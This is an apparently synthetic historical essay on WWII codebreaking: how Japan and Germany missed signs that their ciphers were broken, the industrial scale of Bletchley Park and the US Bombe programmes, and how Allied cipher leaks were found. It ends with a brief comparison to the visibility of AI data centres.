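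Oleson (2021) explains in *The Breaking of JN-25 and its Impact in the War Against Japan* that the US Navy had few cryptanalysts before the war and put diplomatic traffic first. By April 1942 the Navy's cryptanalysts could read parts of JN-25 messages within hours of transmission, according to Station HYPO's *How Codebreakers Helped Secure U.S. Victory in the Battle of Midway* (2025). Kotani goes further in *Japanese Intelligence in WWII*, a study for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, saying that the Americans had fully deciphered the code by the Battle of Midway that June. The more modest claim is easier to believe, since at Midway the Americans needed a trick to find out what one of the code's place names meant.

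### The German warning of May 1941

On 3 May 1941, Oshima reported to Tokyo that a German official named Stahmer had visited him. Stahmer said Germany had learned from a fairly reliable intelligence organisation that the US government was reading the code messages of Kichisaburo Nomura, the Japanese ambassador in Washington, and he asked for drastic steps. In a garbled passage, Oshima seems to have added that Germany was reading Japanese code messages too, which made the report more credible. Oshima sent this warning in Purple, and the US Navy had translated it by 6 May. In 2013, the US National Security Agency (NSA) released the translations of this telegram and those that followed.

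On 5 May, Tokyo told Nomura that the Americans were almost certainly reading his messages and asked whether he suspected anything. The Foreign Ministry sent this in Purple as well, so the Americans could follow the investigation as it happened. Nomura replied the same day that everyone who handled codes and documents took the most stringent precautions. He asked for concrete details, but Tokyo answered on 7 May that the Germans had refused to say how they knew.

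Tokyo did tighten security on 8 May, when the vice foreign minister ordered the embassy to leave the code in the hands of one secretary, Iguchi, and to keep telegraph clerks away from it, however long or urgent the messages. He also wanted the recent telegrams burned. The next day the embassy asked him to relax the rule, because one recent message had taken six men six hours and negotiations with the United States were about to increase the traffic. The embassy proposed that three named clerks help under strict supervision and that another come from Chicago.

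On 20 May Nomura reported that he had discovered for himself that the United States was reading some Japanese codes, though he did not know which. He said he would identify his source by courier or another safe method. The precaution was sensible, but it came after more than two weeks of messages about the leak in a cipher the Americans could read.

The new rules might have stopped a clerk from selling the code or a burglar from photographing it, but they did nothing about an enemy who had worked out the machine from intercepted traffic. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Magic Background Pearl Harbor Vol 2* describes a more relevant precaution from that summer, when the foreign minister told diplomats to avoid code for messages whose contents the enemy already knew. Codebreakers can use such messages as cribs. But by then Rosen's replica had been running for eight months, and the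 Foreign Ministry kept using Purple until the end of the war.

Ignorance of what codebreakers could do hardly explains why Tokyo kept using Purple. Japan had known since Herbert Yardley's 1931 book that Americans had read its diplomatic codes in the 1920s. Its own army could read diplomatic codes of the United States, Britain, France and China, according to Kotani. The vagueness of the warning may have mattered more. Tokyo used several code systems, so Nomura's phrase "some of our codes" could have referred only to less important ones.

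### Midway and the water shortage

In the spring of 1942, American codebreakers at Pearl Harbor learned that Japan was preparing a large operation in the central Pacific. They believed that "AF", the code name for its target, meant Midway Atoll. To confirm this, Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, had the garrison at Midway send an unencrypted message saying that its water evaporators had broken down. American stations soon intercepted a Japanese report that AF was short of water. RealClearHistory's *Intelligence Critical to Outcome at Midway* (2022) credits the idea to Joseph Rochefort, who led the codebreakers, while The Cipher Brief credits Jasper Holmes, an officer on the staff of the fleet's intelligence chief.

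Unlike passive decryption, this ruse left evidence that Japan could have noticed. The Americans chose a piece of information, put it where Japan would hear it and waited for Japan to encipher it. A suspicious listener might have wondered why an exposed garrison was reporting its water problems in plain language. The Japanese could have tested JN-25 with a false report of their own, but like the Germans they apparently never did.

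Japan had other warnings before the battle. Kotani writes that the Allies had obtained code documents from the submarine I-124, which sank off northern Australia in January 1942, and that this caused concern about the navy's codes. The navy's chief of electronic communications also warned the operations staff that the many telegrams about supplies and repairs would expose the plan. New code documents were on their way but did not arrive in time for the operation.

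At Midway, the Japanese fleet expected to surprise the Americans, but it met their carriers and lost. A diary of the naval general staff noted that "the enemy had sensed our plan", and Rear Admiral Ryunosuke Kusaka, who had served with the carrier force, called the leak a major cause of the defeat. The navy nonetheless blamed poor searching and bad coordination with supply ships. Because these failures were real, the staff could explain the defeat without involving the code. According to Kotani, the official explanation did not consider that the Americans might be reading the code.

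### The Chicago Tribune story

On 7 June 1942, the *Chicago Tribune* reported that the US Navy had known in advance about the Japanese plan to attack Midway and the strength of the Japanese force. The story did not mention codebreaking, but a careful reader could have guessed that it was the source. The government brought the case before a grand jury in Chicago. To show what harm the story had done, the navy would have had to testify that it was reading Japanese messages. It refused, and the case ended without charges.

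Anyone in a neutral country could buy the *Tribune*, and the Japanese navy collected American newspapers and magazines through such countries. More than half of the 1,484 items in one of its intelligence files from the last year of the war came from published material. But Kotani does not list the *Tribune* story among the leaks, and historians have found no good evidence that Tokyo noticed it. Some American officers blamed the story for a later change of code, but the Japanese navy changed its codes periodically anyway. A prosecution might have drawn more attention to the story than its publication did.

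### The death of Admiral Yamamoto

On 14 April 1943, several American stations intercepted a message in JN-25D, a later version of the naval code, that gave the itinerary of Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, the commander of Japan's Combined Fleet. *H-018-2* (Cox, 2018) notes that the codebreaking was harder than usual because the Japanese had made changes after losing the submarine I-1 off Guadalcanal in January. According to HistoryNet, Nimitz approved an ambush although he knew it might make the Japanese suspect that their code had been broken. On 18 April, American fighters flying a round trip of more than 800 miles from Guadalcanal shot down Yamamoto's aircraft over the northern Solomon Islands.

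A rough calculation suggests how suspicious this should have looked. Suppose, with invented figures, that American fighters visited that area on one day in twenty. If they came at a random time during twelve hours of daylight, the chance of their arriving within a given twenty minutes would be 1 in 36. The probability of meeting the admiral by luck is then

$$\frac{1}{20} \times \frac{1}{36} = \frac{1}{720}$$

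Suppose that, if the Americans were reading the code, there was an even chance they would learn of the flight and attack it. The ambush would then be 360 times more likely if they were reading the code than if they were not. A staff that initially saw a 0.1% chance that the Americans were reading the code should raise that estimate to about 26% after the ambush.

The Japanese navy investigated and considered whether the Americans had deciphered its code, but it did not replace the code. According to Sunao Sameshima, a naval communications officer quoted by Kotani, the inquiry cleared the code because it found no definitive evidence that the Americans had known the itinerary, the code was strong, and the navy had introduced new random-number tables on 1 April, less than three weeks earlier. The day after the attack, an American broadcast from San Francisco reported only that fighters had shot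 down some Japanese aircraft in the northern Solomons, which made a chance encounter seem more plausible.

History News Network's *Message in old cipher led to Adm. Yamamoto's death* reports that, according to declassified American documents, one of the messages about the trip was in an old cipher that the Japanese should already have destroyed. If so, the new tables could not have protected that message, and Sameshima's strongest argument was irrelevant. The inquiry had checked when the new tables came into force, but apparently not whether every station had stopped using the old ones.

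The Americans found it hard to keep quiet about Yamamoto's death. In October 1943, investigators questioned Major John W. Mitchell after Admiral Ernest King complained that Mitchell had told a war correspondent about it. NCISA History's *Security of Ultra Secret Information Oct 22 1943* (2019) reproduces the record. The correspondent wrote in his diary that the story was the biggest exclusive in the area, if he could get it through. Mitchell said that, to his knowledge, he had never heard of the correspondent.

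### Why Japan kept its ciphers

Like the Germans, Japanese officers thought their ciphers were very strong. Sameshima trusted the recent change of tables much as German specialists trusted Enigma's plugboard. Kotani describes a general arrogance in the navy, summed up as "our codes cannot be deciphered". But belief in the cipher does not explain everything, since Kusaka and the general staff suspected a leak after Midway.

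The difficulty of changing ciphers explains more of Japan's behaviour than of Germany's. To replace JN-25, the navy had to deliver new books to ships and island garrisons across the Pacific, and until every station had them, some would need to use the old ones. A half-finished change can even help the enemy, because messages repeated in both systems supply cribs, as they did with Enigma. This difficulty is a good explanation for the delay before Midway, but a weaker one for the decision to keep the code after Yamamoto's death, because Sameshima says the navy thought replacement unnecessary, not too difficult. For Purple, the embassy's complaint about six men working six hours shows that even a modest security rule was burdensome to follow, but we can't tell from it whether the Foreign Ministry ever considered a new machine.

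Weak counter-intelligence seems to me the most important of the three. In April 1944, two flying boats carrying the Combined Fleet's leaders went down on their way to the Philippines. One held a waterproof case containing code documents and a detailed battle plan. The Americans obtained the case, copied its contents and set it adrift near the crash site. A local man then returned it to the Japanese. The navy asked no questions about the documents, but argued about whether Rear Admiral Shigeru Fukudome, whom guerrillas had captured after the crash, had disgraced himself by becoming a prisoner. It decided that he had not, because guerrillas did not count as a regular army, and soon promoted him.

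Kotani contrasts this with the Japanese army, which had military police and an investigative department, and whose codes the Allies did not read until the last stages of the war. Those organizations may have helped protect the army's codes, but the codes themselves were also different, and Japanese writers still argued fiercely in the 1980s over how secure they had been.

Investigators in both Germany and Japan demanded proof that passive decryption seldom leaves. Sameshima wanted definitive evidence that the Americans had read the itinerary, and Tokyo wanted the Germans to reveal their source. An investigator who waits for such proof will nearly always conclude that the cipher is secure. Germany at least changed its indicators, its plugboard and some of its settings as suspicions grew. Japan changed its naval code after the loss of I-1, when it knew that the enemy might have documents, but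 did much less when its only evidence was that the enemy seemed to know too much.

Historians cannot be as certain about Japan as about Germany. The Japanese army and navy burned most of their intelligence records at the end of the war, and the Americans confiscated much of what survived, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Japan Broke U.S. Code Before Pearl Harbor, Researcher Finds*. Kotani has to rely heavily on officers' recollections of the naval inquiries, and these may make the inquiries sound more thorough than they were. Some of the best evidence about the diplomatic inquiry of 1941 comes from the American decrypts.

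The naval secret came out much sooner than Ultra. In September 1945, newspapers were reporting that codebreaking had led to Yamamoto's death. One such report, Papers Past's *Code Broken*, wrongly dates the break to the spring of 1943. The Americans protected the diplomatic secret for a little longer. According to the Army Security Agency's *Cryptanalytic Section Japanese Foreign Office*, their intelligence teams in occupied Japan initially had orders to stay away from the Foreign Ministry because Japanese diplomats abroad were still using a cipher that the Allies could read. By November, the Americans could interrogate the ministry's codebreakers.

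## Codebreaking at industrial scale and what outsiders could see

Small groups found the decisive ideas against Enigma and Purple, but reading the traffic daily took thousands of people and hundreds of large machines. Alan Turing, the mathematician who designed the British Bombe, reportedly boasted in 1940 that ten of the machines would be enough to break Enigma and keep it broken (Haigh and Priestley, 2020, *Contextualizing Colossus*). Britain eventually built 211 and still needed American help. A few people could keep an idea secret, but outsiders could see the buildings, suppliers and recruits of an operation this large.

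### One message, from radio to commander

Early in 1943, operators at British intercept stations took down German army messages from Morse code. The stations belonged to the Y Service, a network of about 10,000 staff that several ministries ran together. Beaumanor, one of the largest, had 196 radio sets and some 1,300 operators, according to the historian Christopher Smith's *Bletchley Park and Big Science* (2021). Teleprinters or motorcycle dispatch riders brought the texts to Bletchley Park.

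There it went to Hut 6, the section that attacked army and air force Enigma. If Hut 6 did not yet have the day's key, a cryptanalyst looked for a crib and drew up a "menu", a wiring plan for testing it on a Bombe. A member of the Women's Royal Naval Service (a Wren) then prepared the machine. Changing the drums for a new rotor order took ten minutes, and setting up the connections and starting positions took another 35 to 50, according to Wilcox's (2024) *Solving the Enigma*, a history for the NSA. The run took about 16 minutes, according to *Historical background*, an edited version of Bletchley's end-of-war report on the Bombes. Whenever the Bombe stopped, the Wren wrote down the rotor settings and a colleague tested them on a checking machine. Once Hut 6 had the right key, a clerk could turn the ciphertext back into German on a machine that imitated Enigma.

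Hut 3 translated the decrypt and worked out what it meant. Its clerks kept cards on every person, unit, place and piece of equipment, as *Hut 3* describes, so an analyst who found a major named in a new message could look up his earlier appearances. A separate punched-card section, with about 300 machine operators and 100 technicians, catalogued old messages, whose wording supplied new cribs. Finally, Hut 3 sent a signal, marked with a priority of one to five Zs, to the Special Liaison Unit at the relevant command. By the end of the war, about 40 of these units were at work and Hut 3 had sent about 100,000 signals.

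Much of the equipment was there to save time, because a decoded message could lose its value within hours. In Google Arts & Culture's *The women of Bletchley Park*, Rozanne Colchester, who decoded messages at Bletchley, recalled working out at 1.30 one night that Italian bombers would leave Tripoli for Sicily at 4.00. The Royal Air Force received the warning by radio and, as she remembered it, shot down all the bombers.

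### Staff and machines

In October 1941 four codebreakers bypassed their superiors and wrote to Winston Churchill to press for expansion. They complained, among other things, that they had too few women for the auxiliary work. The National Archives' *Record revealed* reproduces Churchill's order that they should have "all they want on extreme priority".

The table below shows the growth that followed. The 1939 staff figure comes from History Hit's *The Codebreakers* (2018). The 1942 and 1943 figures come from *Preliminary Report of Trip to England* (1943), which the US Army cryptologist William Friedman wrote after visiting Bletchley, and the 1945 figure is from Smith. These counts may not cover exactly the same people.

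| Year | Staff at Bletchley Park | British Bombes at year's end | US Navy Bombes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 130 | 0 | 0 |
| 1940 | – | 2 | 0 |
| 1941 | – | 16 | 0 |
| 1942 | 2,100 (summer) | 49 | 0 |
| 1943 | over 4,700 (May) | 99 | 77 (December) |
| 1944 | – | 192 | 96 (spring) |
| 1945 | 8,955 (January) | 211 (May) | 121 |

The Bombe unit began in 1940 with three people in a space 15 feet by 12, where they sometimes ate and slept. It ended the war with 1,676 Wrens and 263 men. From 1941 Bletchley moved most of the Bombes to outstations for security. Wavendon, Adstock and Gayhurst were in the countryside nearby. Stanmore and Eastcote, much larger sites on the edge of London, opened in 1942 and 1943. The local history site MK Heritage puts the number of Bombes at Stanmore alone at between 40 and 80.

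The US Navy built its own Bombes because Germany had added a fourth rotor to its U-boats' Enigma machines, which the existing British machines could not handle. At the National Cash Register Company in Dayton, Ohio, 200 sailors and 600 Waves (women in the US Navy) worked on the Bombes alongside civilians. They built 121 by Wilcox's count, or 120 according to ETHW's *US Naval Computing Machine Laboratory, 1942-1945*. Each weighed 5,000 pounds. The navy installed them at a former girls' school in Washington, where about 3,000 people ran them. By the spring of 1944, they needed an average of twelve hours to find the daily U-boat key. For the rest of the day, the Americans could have a U-boat's message translated about twenty minutes after it was sent.

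According to *Setting the Stage*, the US Army had 331 codebreakers when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. They moved to Arlington Hall in Virginia during the war. By the end of the war, their tabulating rooms alone employed 1,200 people, and the army was using close to 400 IBM machines and a million punched cards a day. The first members of the Women's Army Corps arrived at Arlington Hall in July 1943. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *On This Date in History* calendar (2024) reports that these women processed nearly 4,000 intercepted messages a day.

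Nobody knows Bletchley's total cost, because several ministries shared it and hid parts of it. Smith traced nearly £12 million, enough for more than one and a half King George V-class battleships. Each Bombe cost £7,500, less than a Spitfire.

Friedman thought American cryptanalysts were as good as the British at pure cryptanalysis, but he was astonished by how well the British coordinated thousands of people and exploited German carelessness and fixed habits. His judgment weakens the claim that the advance was mainly intellectual, at least for the daily reading of Enigma messages after the first breaks.

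### Colossus

Breaking the Lorenz cipher, which protected teleprinter traffic between high German army commands, required even faster equipment. Bill Tutte and John Tiltman of Bletchley worked out the structure of this cipher, called Tunny, without ever seeing the Lorenz machine. To read a message, codebreakers still had to find the starting position of each of the machine's twelve wheels.

In November 1942 the Germans stopped transmitting the indicators that had given these positions away. Within weeks Tutte had a statistical method that did without them. It started with two wheels, of 41 and 31 positions, which can begin in 41 × 31 = 1,271 different ways. For each of these, the codebreaker compares the wheels' output with the whole message and counts the coincidences. The correct starting positions should give one of the highest scores. A message of 5,000 characters therefore needs

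$$1{,}271 \times 5{,}000 \approx 6.4 \text{ million}$$

comparisons. A clerk making one comparison a second would need more than ten weeks, without sleep. A machine reading 5,000 characters a second would need 21 minutes. Thomas Flowers, the Post Office engineer who built such a machine, wrote in *The Design of Colossus* that only electronics could make the mathematicians' discovery fast enough to be useful.

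Colossus had about 1,600 vacuum tubes and read messages from a loop of paper tape. A slower machine called Heath Robinson ran its first test message in June 1943, and Colossus did its first job on 5 February 1944, more than a year after Tutte's discovery. By March, Colossus was processing about 15 messages a day and each Robinson only one. Later versions of Colossus tested five starting positions on each pass of the tape, which would reduce the 21 minutes to about four. Bletchley had ten Colossus machines by the end of the war.

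Even Colossus did only part of the work. Haigh and Priestley explain that it usually found the positions of five wheels, and that another section then worked out the remaining seven by hand and decrypted the message on a separate machine. The intercept operators also had to copy the traffic more accurately than before, because errors spoiled Colossus's counts.

### What there was to see

A German reconnaissance aircraft over Bletchley could have photographed a mansion, a growing number of huts and, by 1943, nine new brick buildings. At Stanmore and Eastcote it could have photographed large working blocks, and at Beaumanor the aerials for nearly 200 receivers. Most of this would have looked ordinary in wartime Britain. Eastcote had wings off a quarter-mile corridor, and MK Heritage suggests that the government may first have intended it as a hospital. The aerials would have suggested an intercept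 station, which every large army had.

Electricity use would have revealed little. If we assume each British Bombe drew five kilowatts, all 211 together would have needed about one megawatt, spread over several sites.

People nearby could have noticed more. Hundreds of people worked on the Bombes at the British Tabulating Machine Company's factory in Letchworth. According to The National Museum of Computing's *British Tabulating Machine Company*, a single soldier collected new machines in an army lorry from a loading ramp visible from the main road. In Dayton, Waves marched to the factory in three shifts a day. Recruitment was also visible in government offices, because Churchill's order sent officials to the Ministry of Labour and the Admiralty to ask for staff.

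Published records were surprisingly informative. Parliamentary papers listed the total salaries of the Government Code and Cypher School, the agency based at Bletchley, as part of the Foreign Office's budget. The total rose from £348,878 in 1939 to £1.4 million in 1945. The government hid other payments better, listing £18,429 for Post Office technicians in an appendix under "free services rendered" and paying much of the rest from the secret service budget.

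An internal Post Office record was more specific about the machinery. The entry for 5 February 1943 in BT's *War diary volume 2 transcription* describes a ciphering machine with 400 relays, which engineers had just demonstrated at the Post Office's research station and would ship to Bletchley the following week. A spy who read this would have learned that Bletchley worked with ciphers, but not whether it was breaking foreign ones or making British ones, since the school at Bletchley did both.

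In February 1945, *CHESS* magazine printed a photograph of a Bletchley Park team that had beaten Oxford University 8–4, and named the players. A reader might have wondered why players who had represented England were living near an obscure railway town.

### Cover stories, compartments and oaths

At Letchworth the managers deliberately kept security low-key, and the lorries had no escort. In Dayton, armed Marines guarded the building and individual rooms inside it, and the navy said its people had come to train on tabulating machines. The public knew the company there made bomb fuses and shell casings, so guards at the door would not have seemed strange.

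Most of the workers knew too little to give much away. The Waves soldered wires onto drums without knowing what the drums were for. An engineer chose from 28 colours of wire and numbered the contacts from 0 to 25, so that nobody would notice the number 26 and think of the alphabet. Sue Eskey, one of the Waves, made the connection anyway but told nobody. At Bletchley, the staff of Hut 3 could not enter Hut 6. In April 1940 only about 30 officers outside the codebreaking agency and the Secret Intelligence Service knew where the agency's intelligence really came from.

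The British limited these divisions where they would have done too much harm. Codebreakers and intelligence analysts worked side by side because, as the British told Friedman, separating them would have made the work much less efficient.

Recruits also had to promise silence. Torfrida Cox, a Bombe operator, recalled signing the Official Secrets Act to join a category of Wrens called Station X, which later became P5 for security reasons. When the Waves reached Washington, the navy assembled them in a chapel. There, an officer whom many of them took for the chaplain told them, according to Eskey, that talking about their work would be treason and that they would be shot for it.

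The precautions did not always work. Viscount Camrose, who owned the *Daily Telegraph*, found out that the agent Boniface was a cover for codebreaking, but did not print it. John Cairncross, a translator at Bletchley, passed intelligence from there to the Soviet Union.

### Whether Germany looked

It is unclear whether German intelligence ever searched for these sites. The inquiries into Enigma do not seem to have included a hunt for Allied codebreaking machinery. A German naval report gave good reason to start one in July 1944, when it raised the possibility that such machinery existed. The Allies already had about 200 Bombes by then, and an agent watching the loading ramp at Letchworth could have helped to confirm it.

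German bombs landed on or near several of the sites. Two fell on Bletchley Park, incendiaries hit Eastcote in February 1944, and that December a V-1 flying bomb came down about 120 yards from the working block at Stanmore, where some 180 people were on shift. Nobody died at Eastcote or Stanmore, and there is no sign that the Germans were aiming at codebreakers. A single successful raid on either outstation could have destroyed dozens of Bombes, so the fact that Germany apparently never tried is some evidence that it did not know what was there.

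### Signs of effort and signs of success

A German search would probably have shown that the Allies were putting great effort into breaking ciphers, but it would have been much harder to tell whether the effort was succeeding. In February 1942 the Atlantic U-boats began using the fourth rotor, and Bletchley could not read their messages again until December. Over that year the number of British Bombes rose from 16 to 49, and the number of Wrens rose from 159 in March to 613 in December. Bletchley was reading other traffic in the meantime, but its growth did not show that it could read the U-boat messages, because codebreakers also ask for more machines when they are failing.

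Factory orders could have been just as misleading. Bletchley ordered 24 Robinsons a month before engineers had assembled the first one. It planned 34 Bombes with Cobra, a high-speed attachment for the fourth rotor, then cut the number to 12 after long delays and quarrels between the designers. In the United States, Vannevar Bush of MIT tried repeatedly to build codebreaking machines that used microfilm, with little success. Even insiders could not tell in advance which machines would work. Smith quotes a history of Turing's section that describes "long and bitter battles" over whether to pay for the Bombes.

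A long production run would have been better evidence, since few governments spend years buying a machine that does not work. The Bombe's design would have revealed even more. Its drums came in sets of three and had 26 positions each, like Enigma's rotors, so a German cryptologist who saw one could probably have guessed its purpose.

Even a complete count of the Bombes would not have revealed how often they found a key. According to *Historical background*, the British machines ran 36,002 jobs during the war and solved 20,414 of them, or 57%. Operators missed another 505 solutions, and most of the remaining jobs presumably started from a wrong crib. Germany would have needed to see the decrypts, or recruit somebody like Cairncross who handled them, to find out which of its keys the Allies had.

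### The comparison with AI data centres

AI data centres are far larger than the wartime sites, and much of the information about them is public. The International Energy Agency estimates that the world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, as Enlit World reported in April 2026. That averages 55 gigawatts, some 50,000 times the megawatt assumed above for all of Britain's Bombes. In November 2026 the agency projected that the total would reach 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable.

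These figures cover data centres of every kind, but they give a fair idea of how much companies are investing in computing. They are a much poorer guide to what the models can do, because an outsider could not use electricity use alone to distinguish a training run that produced a much better model from one of the same size that disappointed its developers.

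## How wartime breaks were discovered or lost

Several codebreaking successes of the 1930s and 1940s ended while the codebreakers still needed them. Sometimes the target discovered that its messages were being read, and sometimes it changed its cipher for other reasons without knowing about the break.

### The four-rotor Enigma

On 1 February 1942 the Atlantic U-boats switched to M4, an Enigma with a fourth rotor, and to separate daily keys that Bletchley Park called Shark. Dönitz had become suspicious when his results worsened, according to Cipher Machines and Cryptology. The Abwehr assured him that nobody could break Enigma, but he insisted on improving it.

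The British knew the fourth rotor was coming. Erskine writes in *Breaking Naval Enigma (Dolphin and Shark)* that Bletchley had worked out its wiring in December 1941. But at about the same time, the U-boats received a new edition of a small codebook, which they used to shorten weather reports before enciphering them on Enigma. Bletchley had been reconstructing the shortened reports from a weaker weather cipher and using them as cribs. With the new edition, Bletchley lost those cribs, and the Bombes were useless without them, so it could not read Shark for more than ten months.

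Codebooks from a sinking submarine gave Bletchley a way back into German naval Enigma. On 30 October 1942 the British destroyer Petard forced U-559 to the surface near Port Said. Lieutenant Anthony Fasson and Able Seaman Colin Grazier went aboard with Tommy Brown, a sixteen-year-old who worked in the canteen, and Fasson passed the codebooks up to Brown. Fasson and Grazier drowned when the submarine sank. The books reached Bletchley on 24 November, according to Codes and Ciphers' *The Breaking of German Naval Enigma*.

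After hundreds of Bombe runs, Bletchley's naval section found that U-boats sending weather reports left the fourth rotor in a neutral position. In that position M4 worked exactly like the old three-rotor machine, so the codebreakers could ignore the rotor's other 25 settings. A search through 60 rotor orders took about 17 hours instead of 442. On 13 December Bletchley sent the Admiralty the positions of more than a dozen U-boats. Erskine estimates that the decrypts probably helped save at least 500,000 tons of shipping in December and January alone.

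On 10 March 1943 the German navy replaced the weather codebook again. Bletchley feared another blackout of several months, but it was reading Shark again in nine days and broke it on 90 of the 112 days to the end of June. It now used the short signals that U-boats sent when they sighted a convoy. Bletchley had the codebook for those from U-559 too, and the U-boats also sent them with the fourth rotor in neutral.

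The blackout weakens the claim that Ultra was mainly an intellectual advance. Erskine doubts that, without the captured books, Bletchley could have broken Shark before its four-rotor Bombes arrived in June 1943, "if then". Germany didn't know the British had lost the ability to read Shark, so it had no particular reason to correct the habit that let them read it again.

### Naval Cypher No. 3

While Bletchley was struggling with Shark, the B-Dienst, the German navy's codebreaking service, was reading Naval Cypher No. 3, which the British and Americans used for Atlantic convoys. Like JN-25, it was a codebook with a layer of encipherment on top. Britain introduced it for transatlantic messages in June 1941. By December 1942 the B-Dienst was reading 80% of these messages, according to the Naval Historical Society of Australia, and it later read some orders to convoys ten or twenty hours before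 the ships carried them out.

*Compromise of Allied Codes and Ciphers by German Naval Communication Intelligence*, a chapter of a US Navy history, explains why the cipher was weak. It carried far too much traffic, much of it standard announcements of sailings, routes and meeting points. The call signs also helped the Germans guess a message's subject. Once they had the basic codebook, they could read part of the text from only two or three messages enciphered with the same stretch of a table.

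The Atlantic Section, the US Navy team that studied decrypted U-boat messages, became alarmed in February 1943. On the night of the 18th, U-boat command, which had been waiting for an eastbound convoy, rearranged three groups of submarines within half an hour. The move put them in position to catch a westbound convoy, ON 166, which the Allies had just diverted. On 26 February the section sent a warning to the headquarters of Admiral King, who commanded the US fleet.

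To prove its suspicion, the section had to match a German message to an Allied one, but it did not receive the Allied routing messages. It had to fight even for daily estimates of the convoys' positions. The most revealing German messages were also hard to read, because officers had enciphered them twice.

The section found its proof in May. *Compromise of Naval Ciphers #3 and #5*, another chapter of the Navy history, compares a German message with a report from a convoy escort. The German message placed convoy HX 237 at 43°57'N, 48°25'W on the evening of 6 May. The escort's report, which the section found when it finally gained access to the convoy files, gave 43°56'N, 48°27'W for the same minute. The German position was the centre of a square on the German navy's map grid, which explained the small difference.

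A rough calculation shows how strong this evidence was. Suppose that, without decrypts, the Germans could have placed the convoy only somewhere in a stretch of ocean 300 nautical miles square. If each grid square was six miles across, they had

$$\left(\frac{300}{6}\right)^2 = 2{,}500$$

squares to choose from. A correct position is then 2,500 times likelier if they had read the escort's report than if they were guessing. Even a staff that started with a 0.1% chance of a broken cipher should have raised its estimate to about 71% after this one message. The losses at sea in the earlier examples were much weaker evidence.

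The British had reached the same conclusion, and proposed changing the encipherment tables every week until a new codebook was ready. But signs of the leak kept appearing, so the Allies introduced the new system, Naval Cypher No. 5, on 10 June. This was nearly four months after the section's first alarm and less than a month after it found proof.

The British had recorded cases of compromise before May and could have acted sooner. The Navy history says that nobody acted on these cases, although the Naval Historical Society of Australia reports that British precautions shut the Germans out from mid-December 1942 until February. The Navy history also says that British and American communications were so tangled that nobody seemed to know how often a message might go out, or in which systems. Divided agencies had slowed the Allies, as they did the Germans investigating Enigma.

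German codebreaking became easier to detect by May 1943, because U-boat command was losing the battle and had begun passing on everything it could, including decrypts it should have disguised. The Navy history counts at least fifteen suspected or confirmed cases that month, up from three to five a month from January to April. It concludes that U-boat command was sacrificing its best source when its fleet could no longer use the information.

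The B-Dienst partly recovered. By September the Atlantic Section feared that the B-Dienst was reading Naval Cypher No. 5, but the British thought low-grade sources could explain what the Germans knew. The section matched one German message to an Allied one in October and another in November. After that it found no more matches, and by then Allied aircraft were keeping the U-boats from making much use of the information.

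### Colonel Fellers's reports

In North Africa, the leak came through the reports that Colonel Bonner Fellers, the US military attaché in Cairo, radioed to Washington. He had excellent access to the British command and described its units, losses and plans at length. New Lines Magazine's *The Espionage That Won — and Almost Lost — the War at El Alamein* traces the leak to the autumn of 1941, when Italian agents opened the safe of the attaché at the US embassy in Rome, photographed the codebook inside and put it back where they had found it. By January 1942 Italy had shared the code with Germany.

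*The Lost Keys to El Alamein*, by Flicke, who worked for the German intercept service, traces how one message sent from Cairo reached Rommel, the German commander in Africa. Cairo sent it at about eight in the morning, a cryptanalyst in Berlin had it at nine, and Rommel had the text at about half past eleven. The message described British raids planned for that night on Axis airfields, and most of the raids failed. The CIA's editor warned that Flicke habitually exaggerated what intercepts achieved and that, according to better testimony, Rommel was defeated mainly because he lacked tanks and guns.

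Even with a stolen codebook, the Germans had to keep up with changes to the tables that disguised its code groups. In *Supplement to the Report on the Decipherment of Telegrams of Colonel Fellers*, Flicke (1949) recalls that new tables sometimes put them two or three weeks behind that spring. The first time they read a message on the day Cairo sent it was 26 May, when Rommel began his offensive. Flicke was astonished that the Americans didn't change the tables again during the battle.

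The British found the leak by reading Enigma. On 24 April 1942 they intercepted a German air force message that described British plans and cited a "particularly reliable source". Margaret Storey, a 24-year-old who had joined Bletchley as an untrained clerk, searched Axis messages for signs of leaks. She first suspected an agent in Cairo. Then, on 10 June, Bletchley deciphered a report that British training was "inferior according to American ideas", a phrase that only an American was likely to write.

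Bletchley alerted Washington, where William Friedman replied that the army had already replaced the code, so enemy agents were the likelier explanation. Edward Travis, Bletchley's director, then sent him the German text about the airfield raids. It was almost a translation of a message from Fellers, who was still using the old code. By 16 June Washington had confirmed the leak. The head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, told Churchill that if the leak continued after the code changed, "we shall then know for certain that there is a traitor in Cairo".

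The order to change the code was ready on 17 June, but the commercial company that carried such messages failed to send it for a week. New Lines Magazine dates the end of the leak to 24 or 25 June, while Flicke dates it to 29 June. Fellers switched to a cipher machine that the Germans had not broken by the time they left Africa.

Flicke never guessed why the code had changed. He blamed a warning from a Vatican official and a German radio play of 27 June, in which an American attaché in Cairo sent Washington extensive information. He also observed that any heavily used code eventually needs replacing. Because a code change has so many ordinary explanations, the Allies could stop the leak without exposing the source that had revealed it.

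### Decrypts as a warning system

Both discoveries depended on Ultra. Storey and the Atlantic Section could see Allied secrets in decrypted German messages, so they did not have to judge how strong the Allied ciphers were. In September 1943 the British caught another leak this way, when decrypts from the Mediterranean showed that Germany had read a message in an American Hagelin cipher. German and Japanese investigators lacked this sort of evidence when they tried to explain lost ships.

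Evidence that a code had been broken took time to interpret, because a careful enemy disguises where its information came from, as the Allies did with Ultra. According to the Navy history, proof usually requires a blunder by the enemy, such as a quotation that can have come from only one message.

Losing a break could also mean losing warnings that one's own ciphers had been broken. The evidence that Germany was reading Naval Cypher No. 3 appeared in U-boat traffic, which Bletchley could not read for most of 1942. Germany's new Enigma therefore probably helped to hide the B-Dienst's success, though nobody had planned it for that purpose. Likewise, a decrypted Allied report made Dönitz worry about his own ciphers in the spring of 1943. After the Allies replaced Naval Cypher No. 3 that June, he was less likely to see another such report.

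### Sweden's break and the Finnish leak

German teleprinter messages to and from Norway passed through Swedish cables, enciphered by a machine that the British later called Sturgeon. In 1940 the Swedish mathematician Arne Beurling worked out how the machine operated in two weeks with pen and paper, according to Uppsala University's *Arne Beurling*. He had only intercepted ciphertext. The machine's ten wheels could start in about $8.9 \times 10^{17}$ different ways, so this was another cipher broken despite a large keyspace. From that autumn, the Swedes used purpose-built devices to decipher the traffic continuously, and it became their best source on German preparations for invading the Soviet Union.

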